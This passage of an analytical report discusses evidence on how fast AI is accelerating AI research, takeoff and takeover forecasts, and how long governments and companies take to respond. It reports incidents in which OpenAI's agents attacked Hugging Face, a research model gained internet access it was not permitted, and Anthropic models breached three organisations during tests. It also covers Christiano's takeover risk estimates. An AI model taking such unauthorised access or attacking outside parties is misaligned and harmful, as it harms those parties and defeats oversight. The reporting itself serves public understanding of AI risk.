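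Another way to estimate the gain is to measure code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked through several standard economic models and found that all of them imply researchers became more than twice as productive. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is only fourfold. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues disagree and that only Claude had checked the mathematics.

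These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's view that AI causes most of the acceleration. Under the table's assumptions, staff would have to be almost six times as productive for AI to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold. They may have reached that level by October, using newer models than those Redwood and Kwa considered. The table also leaves out any compute that AI may save, for example by making experiments run faster on the same chips. Alternatively, AI may account for less than 80 per cent of the acceleration.

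### What Anthropic published and what it held back

METR kept the right to state its overall conclusions and to say where Anthropic's redactions mattered to those conclusions. METR warns that because most of the key evidence is missing, the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than it should.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one to withhold, for example, a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed. However, METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

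Anthropic's interests could also bias its figure in either direction. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. But its safety policy treats a twofold acceleration as "dramatic", so a high figure could bring extra obligations and scrutiny.

Anthropic's public statements have stayed just below that threshold. In August, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under 2. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was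 occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times and did not find a sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

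The differences between 1.7 and 1.9, and between 1.97 and 2, are much smaller than the uncertainty in these figures, so a rule that takes effect at exactly 2 is hard to apply. Anthropic could place itself below 2, or METR could place it above 2, without either making an error. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

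Outsiders also learn about progress late. Model 2 finished training in July, and METR's assessment appeared in November. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, the four-month delay hid as much progress as it used to make in about eight months. McCandlish said Anthropic would share its own analysis of its pace within weeks of METR's. The company could also make METR's work easier to check by releasing Models 2 to 4, or by letting other evaluators score them.

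### Whether something will stop it

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it says it is not confident in its current view of the possible bottlenecks, which changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

METR found nothing evident that would prevent further *progress*, which Lorica overstates as nothing obvious that would prevent further *acceleration*. Anthropic could keep improving its models at twice the old pace for a year without that pace increasing. METR does see a significant risk of faster acceleration, because it observed neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns, but that is a weaker claim than predicting it. Several forecasters still shortened their timelines after reading the assessment.

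thezvi thinks they should have expected it. The newsletter notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both said publicly that AI was accelerating their work. The companies turned out to be better guides to the direction than many outside experts. That does not make their figures reliable, since most of the evidence for METR's higher estimate came from Anthropic too.

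### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has published a different measure, an index of how much of its own AI research it has automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

Claude counts as leading a piece of work once its contribution passes a threshold, so the increase, though remarkable, does not mean that AI contributed 26 times as much. If Claude was already just below the threshold on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large group of them above it by August. For the same reason, the index could stall later if the remaining tasks are much harder. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect both the level and the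 trend.

Claude can lead a quarter of the research even though METR finds it unable to make the most important contributions alone, because some work matters more than other work. The share of work AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger acceleration has to come from the help people get with the other 74 per cent.

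A continued rise in the index could be a useful warning. When Claude assists with research, it can speed up the work a good deal while people still make the main decisions and notice problems. As Claude leads more of the work, it waits for people less often, but they also watch fewer of the steps. An outside evaluator could test the index by rating a random sample of the same projects without seeing Claude's ratings.

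### What happens to tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has released more detailed records than Anthropic. In September 2026 it published monthly figures for January to July on how often its agents succeeded at research tasks of different lengths. In November it added later months and revised its method. Google published a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam uses these records to make the strongest empirical case against an imminent intelligence explosion. He calculates that the length of task agents complete 80 per cent of the time is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for failures that were not the agent's fault, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks or broken tools.

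Benchmarks suggest much longer time horizons than the companies' figures do. Among the models in METR's sample, the 80 per cent time horizon doubled with every five-point increase on the Epoch index. When Naam extends that relationship to recent models, it predicts horizons of roughly six to nine hours, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, overestimated the real horizons by more than a hundredfold.

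Some of the gap comes from basing task times on different people. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the particular code might be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this but replies that the gaps are larger than tenfold. If the full factor of ten applies, OpenAI's gap shrinks from 33-fold to about 3.3-fold. That is less than two doublings, so at one doubling every four months, benchmarks would be only about seven months ahead of real work.

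Part of the prediction is also extrapolated. The longest 80 per cent horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so differences in expertise could explain most of the gap between real work and METR's measured benchmark results.

The length of the horizon also depends on the choice of 80 per cent as the required success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours, so they probably complete about half of those that take around two hours. An assistant that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours, and she needs ten minutes to give it to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds half the time and she does the rest by hand, her average time per task falls to 70 minutes, making her 1.7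 times as fast. Short horizons are therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

They are harder to reconcile with AI doing research alone. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of completing each step of a ten-step project gets through all ten without a mistake only 11 per cent of the time. Unless it can find and repair its own errors, someone has to keep checking its work. Naam's evidence on this point is strong, and it fits the failures Kirgis and colleagues saw when they gave agents a whole research project.

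How long the gap lasts depends on how quickly the real horizon grows. Naam notes that exponential growth soon overtakes even large differences. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent benchmark pace. But he finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and there would be much more time to prepare than the benchmarks suggest.

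Four months at one company is a short record, though, and the tasks may have changed during that time. People tend to give a better agent harder work. Suppose that in June 80 per cent of the tasks are easy, and the agent completes 90 per cent of the easy tasks and 50 per cent of the hard ones, or 82 per cent overall. By October it completes 95 per cent of the easy tasks and 60 per cent of the hard ones, but only 40 per cent of the tasks are now easy. Its overall rate falls to 74 per cent even though it has improved at both kinds of task. Sorting tasks by length would not remove this problem if the hard ones were vaguer instead of longer.

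The records could also be biased the other way, making an agent look more capable than it is, because researchers may not give it tasks they are sure it will fail. OpenAI could separate these effects by saving a sample of real research tasks from one month and running each later model on the same sample.

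## Forecasts and expert surveys on how fast and how soon

Most forecasters turn this conflicting evidence into a date for some milestone, such as AI that can take over AI research. Far fewer estimate how long AI would then take to become much more capable than people.

### What AI researchers expect of the feedback loop

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. In one question, it asks them how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

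When a 2016 survey asked AI researchers how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct, 12 per cent said quite likely, 17 per cent likely, 21 per cent about an even chance, 24 per cent unlikely and 26 per cent quite unlikely. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, slightly more than half gave it at least an even chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, though each answered only some of the questions.

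These answers are weaker evidence for a fast takeoff than they seem. The argument is that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster, so people can agree with it and still expect slower progress. The argument is also about technology in general, not just AI.

Another question bears more directly on how long a takeoff would last. It starts from the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of that point, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. On those numbers, a takeoff of a few months is possible but unlikely.

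### The takeoff in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A supplement to the scenario gives a calendar month for each stage and estimates how much AI would speed up research on AI software.

| Month in 2027 | Stage | Speed of software research, compared with people working without AI |
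|---|---|---|
| March | AI does all the work of the best programmers, faster and more cheaply | 5 times |
| August | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| November | AI vastly better than the best human researchers at AI research | 250 times |
| December | AI vastly better than the best humans at almost all mental work | 2,000 times |

The gaps between stages shrink from five months to three to one. A government that acted when AI took over programming would have nine months before the last stage, and one that waited for the superhuman AI researcher would have four.

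The AI 2027 scenario was faster than most of its authors expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario was published, and his co-authors' medians extended into the early 2030s. The newsletter's writer, also a co-author, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

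In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by February 2026 most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, and its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 per cent, though they thought this a worse guide. At 65 per cent, the takeoff would come later and last longer than the scenario's one year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

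By August, with more data, the group put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario's worst quantitative miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it. They had also imagined that China would merge its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. In both cases, society responded more slowly than they had imagined.

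Every prediction that anyone can check so far is about the period before the takeoff, so this grading doesn't test forecasts of the takeoff itself. A forecaster could be right about 2025 and 2026 but wrong about how quickly one stage leads to the next.

### How the dates moved between 2025 and August 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that Kokotajlo's own forecast was now "around 2030" and that the new model put superintelligence in 2034.

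The forecast dates soon began moving earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians for the same milestone of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland differed far more on how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo saw an 80 per cent chance of a date between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's equivalent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

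They reached these dates in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from the revenue of the leading AI company, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. They trusted the last method most. In its simplest form, they assumed that the extra speed programmers get from AI keeps doubling at a steady rate, and calculated when it would reach the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

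The table shows how the date changes with the two numbers that are hardest to measure.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra speed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | about May 2030 |

The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for one unusually strong model. The figure of 1.04 comes from METR's second trial with programmers, which was flawed. The forecast date differs by two and a half years depending on which source is used.

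Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because he guessed the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

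The August update also made takeoff somewhat slower in the group's model by including the training run that a company needs before it can use a software improvement. Halstead suspected that the model left out other steps that must happen in order, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Lifland adjusted toward a faster takeoff because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips.

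### The November update

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the group's forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also saw a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. On those odds, AI could easily go from being able to replace a company's researchers to being able to replace nearly every office worker in less than a year.

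They based the change on several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
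| Extend the growing boost to research from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that the software loop accelerates | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's own model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods don't account for AI further speeding up its own development, so their forecasts could be too slow. But the methods share much of their evidence. The last row relies directly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, another relies on Anthropic's ratings of its own work, and two use what staff report about their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues call METR's heavily redacted report their biggest source.

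They calculate from it an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. If the pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, the same calculation would give 1.24. That is barely above the 1.2 the group assumes for May 2026 in one version of its forecast, so the emergency would largely disappear.

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model gave a chance of less than 4 per cent that AI's speed-up of progress would reach 1.7 by November. When a result is this unlikely under a model, either the model or the result may be wrong. Suppose that METR would report a figure this high half the time if the speed-up were really that large, and one time in ten if it were not. Someone who started at 4 per cent should then move only to about 17 per cent. If METR would wrongly report such a figure only one time in a hundred, they should move to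 68 per cent. How far to revise a forecast therefore depends on how reliable METR's estimate is, which the redactions make hard for outsiders to judge.

The group looked for the flaw in its model but did not firmly identify one. It may have been wrong in December to expect so little help from AI before full automation. If so, the later dates it published that winter were a mistake, and the original scenario was more accurate. The group estimated that AI's contribution in November was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, AI's boost to software research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario.

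Much also depends on research taste. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but the tasks had checkable answers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on whole research projects showed poor taste. If taste on checkable tasks is a poor predictor of taste on other tasks, extrapolating recent scores in a straight line will predict the milestone too early.

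thezvi agrees that dates should move closer but thinks some people are overreacting. The newsletter puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though it would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be slow, gave three public lectures in Toronto in the same week as the update. He had run AI safety at the American government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, but he spoke for himself. He says in the transcript that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals when no person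 or government could stop them.

He put numbers on several different events, which are easy to confuse:

- He gives about two chances in three that AI progress will keep accelerating, up from one in two a couple of months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).
- If nobody slows down, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, as Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports from an interview.
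- If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast.

Infobae reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. The newer one-in-three figure isn't a revision of the 4 per cent, because AI that could overthrow a government might not try to, and because the newer figure assumes that nobody slows down. Christiano says that any number is a subjective opinion, since no quantitative model or set of comparable past events exists for a takeover.

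In October, before METR had published, Christiano was already warning of a "real chance" that within six to 18 months humanity would struggle to defeat AI systems that fought it, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Besides METR's work, he cited in the lectures a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year earlier and does around 40 per cent now. He also argued that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October than people had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is "messier" and needs more compute, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), but pointed out that companies are putting far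 more money and attention into automating it.

If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and the economy then took off, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling of world output he expected in 2018 would never have happened.

### Wider panels and much later dates

Larger and more varied groups expect all this much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts alongside "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then,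 the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047.

The condition makes those dates look earlier than they are. The typical expert sees only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80 per cent.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median forecast in late July was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, from roughly 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from roughly 1,900. These medians and the institute's survey are older than METR's assessment, so they don't show how either group would respond to it.

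### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Metaculus users forecast a four-year gap between their two milestones because the second is harder. The weaker system has to pass a set of language tests and play an old video game. The stronger one must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. An AI might be a superhuman AI researcher without meeting either milestone.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap is probably due to how the question was framed.

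The largest disagreement, a gap of more than 20 years, reflects different beliefs about what AI will be able to do rather than different definitions. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than *top* experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The institute's experts give a roughly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, although AGI as the institute defines it is easier to achieve.

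The table lists the main forecasts. Where a forecaster has chosen superintelligence itself as the milestone, there is no further interval to report.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Time from there to far more capable AI | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI does all programming | March 2027 | 9 months | A fast scenario, not a median |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Quite possibly under a year | No deliberate slowdown |
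| thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | Short | No slowdown |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | AI able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 by November 2027 | Already included | No slowdown |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Already included | None stated |
| Erdil | AI better than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Already included | None stated |
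| Metaculus | First general AI | October 2032 | Not asked | Someone announces it publicly |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Not stated | None stated |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 (2022 survey) | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 2050 | Not asked | AGI arrives before 2100 |

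Dwarkesh Patel's date comes from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, who helped write the review of explosive growth discussed earlier, gives his odds in a conversation with Kokotajlo, summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The forecast for knowledge work comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which also estimates even odds that AI would be doing half of that work within ten years of being able to do 90 per cent of the jobs.

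Forecasters who expect human-level AI early also tend to expect a short interval between it and much more capable AI. This is partly because both expectations follow from the same assumption. If AI already speeds up AI research a great deal, it will reach the human level sooner and progress beyond it faster.

### What the forecasts are worth

Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing AGI would need, using comparisons such as the human brain, and when companies could afford it. Her answer was around the 2050s. In 2023 Davidson added recursive self-improvement to her approach, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions have held up well but calls her conclusion about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so this verdict compares her forecast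 with newer forecasts rather than with the actual date.

In early 2026, a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that they would soon level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that the next model's time horizon was well above the team's curve. All such growth must slow eventually, but forecasters can't infer from that when it will. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

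Forecasts of imminent change have failed too. Vinge was already apologising for thirty years of them in 1993, and Naam thinks the newest ones repeat the error by relying on benchmarks over records of real work. Kokotajlo's dates moved from 2028 to around 2030 and then to 2027 in 19 months, although the milestones differed slightly. Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but an agency that takes three years to set up can't change its schedule every quarter.

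No forecaster has a track record of predicting takeoff speed, because no takeoff has happened. Forecasts that assume no slowdown also cannot be checked if a slowdown occurs.

The alarmed forecasters' predictions are also not independent of one another. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how small this world is, noting that Cotra now works at METR and is married to Christiano. People who share friends and evidence are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors in five equally good forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only about as informative as that of 1.2 independent forecasts.

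Each group also selects its members differently. People who expect AI to be dangerous soon are more likely to take a job forecasting it, and some safety organisations raise money more easily when the danger seems urgent. According to Infobae, Gizmodo made this point but thought it cynical to consider nothing else. AI Impacts surveys people who know the technology but may never have practised forecasting, and only about 15 per cent of those it invited in 2023 replied. Superforecasters have practised, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two and resemble past events.

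Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20 per cent and over 50 per cent wasn't huge, and that a serious plan is needed in either case. They also made predictions that can soon be tested. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by then, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

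## How long governments and companies have taken to respond

No takeoff has happened yet, but governments and AI companies have already had to respond to many developments in AI, and the dates of most of those responses are public. In each response, someone notices a problem, someone with the authority to act decides what to do, and people then put the measure into force. It helps to time these three stages separately because better monitoring, for example, would not shorten a two-year wait between passing a law and its taking effect.

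### Laws and agreements

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, outlined its plans for AI in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and the member states approved it in May, 37 months after the proposal. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the first bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, followed in August 2025. The Commission could not fine those developers until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law.

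Five years is a slightly unfair measure, since ChatGPT didn't exist when the European Commission wrote its proposal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to impose duties on the developers of such models. Europe took 44 months from the release to get rules it could enforce with fines. In roughly the same period, METR's time horizon for the best AI models grew from a few minutes to at least 16 hours.

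The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, have taken longer still. They were due to start in August 2026, but six days beforehand an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the date to December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the new date is August 2028. According to Legal 500, the official reasons were that technical standards were late and that national authorities took too long to set up. Lawmakers had made their decision in good time but underestimated the work needed to carry it out. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market by the new date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

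A regulator can also gain powers before it has enough staff to use them. Since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff the week before these powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By 24 November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so some of these powers were in use within four months.

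The EU has moved much faster on a narrower problem. The same amending law banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, it came into force in July 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December. That day the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It could ask immediately because an older law, the Digital Services Act, already gave it the power to demand information.

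American states have been quicker than the EU with their general rules for advanced AI:

- **California.** The governor signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, in September 2025. It took effect three months later. But he had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and legislators had introduced that one in February 2024, so California took about 23 months in all.
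- **New York.** Legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, in March 2025. The governor signed it that December, lawmakers finished amending it in spring 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- **Illinois.** The governor signed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of AI developers, but the audits start only in 2028.

Congress could still override these laws. A draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in October would have pre-empted a good deal of state law, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Congress passed a similar bill in 2027, it could replace the Illinois audits before the first one took place, and companies might then wait for a new federal start date.

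Governments can reach voluntary agreements much sooner. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

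Both agreements came within 11 weeks of the disclosure, though the attack was not their only cause. They were reached quickly partly because they required so little. No court can enforce the accord, and the incident channel proves useful only when a government has bad news and decides to share it, so neither could easily be counted as a working measure on the day it was announced.

### Incidents and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

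The companies acted within weeks of learning that something was wrong, but they sometimes took far longer to find out. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

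OpenAI responded faster the second time. On 20 September, one of its research models gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have stopped training on the day of the incident or very soon after. During the pause, it set teams of agents to test its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found.

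Most of the evidence for those repairs comes from OpenAI. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

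The tests also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a free program that much of the web uses to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February but had not realised that the flaw was a security problem, so they had not released a new version. Users got the correction only months later, after OpenAI reported the flaw.

Anthropic took longer to notice problems. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By the end of August it had halted some outside tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Separately, a gap in the automated filters meant to stop people using Claude for chemical or biological weapons went unnoticed for 11 months, according to a security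 blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Companies have also slowed down without an incident to prompt them. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft before training the next generation. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

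Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. The article concedes that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also mentions a longer delay that got less attention at the time, when, by Amodei's account, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June.

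A pause protects people only by giving more time to prepare other measures, and only the company that pauses gains that time. Six extra weeks are plenty for repairs like those OpenAI made in September, but they are only about an eighth of the year between the signing of the RAISE Act and the date it takes effect.

### How long strong security would take

Some of the slowest measures, such as protecting a model's weights, do not require legislation. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, defined a series of security levels for protecting weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the highest, Security Level 5, as protection that should plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable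 state hackers.

Reaching that level could take five years of research and development and a massive investment, according to a summary of the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The same summary put most AI companies at level 2 or 3. If five years is right, a company that started when RAND published its report would finish in 2029, and one that started at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2031. RAND urged companies to start investing immediately in case AI improved rapidly over the next few years.

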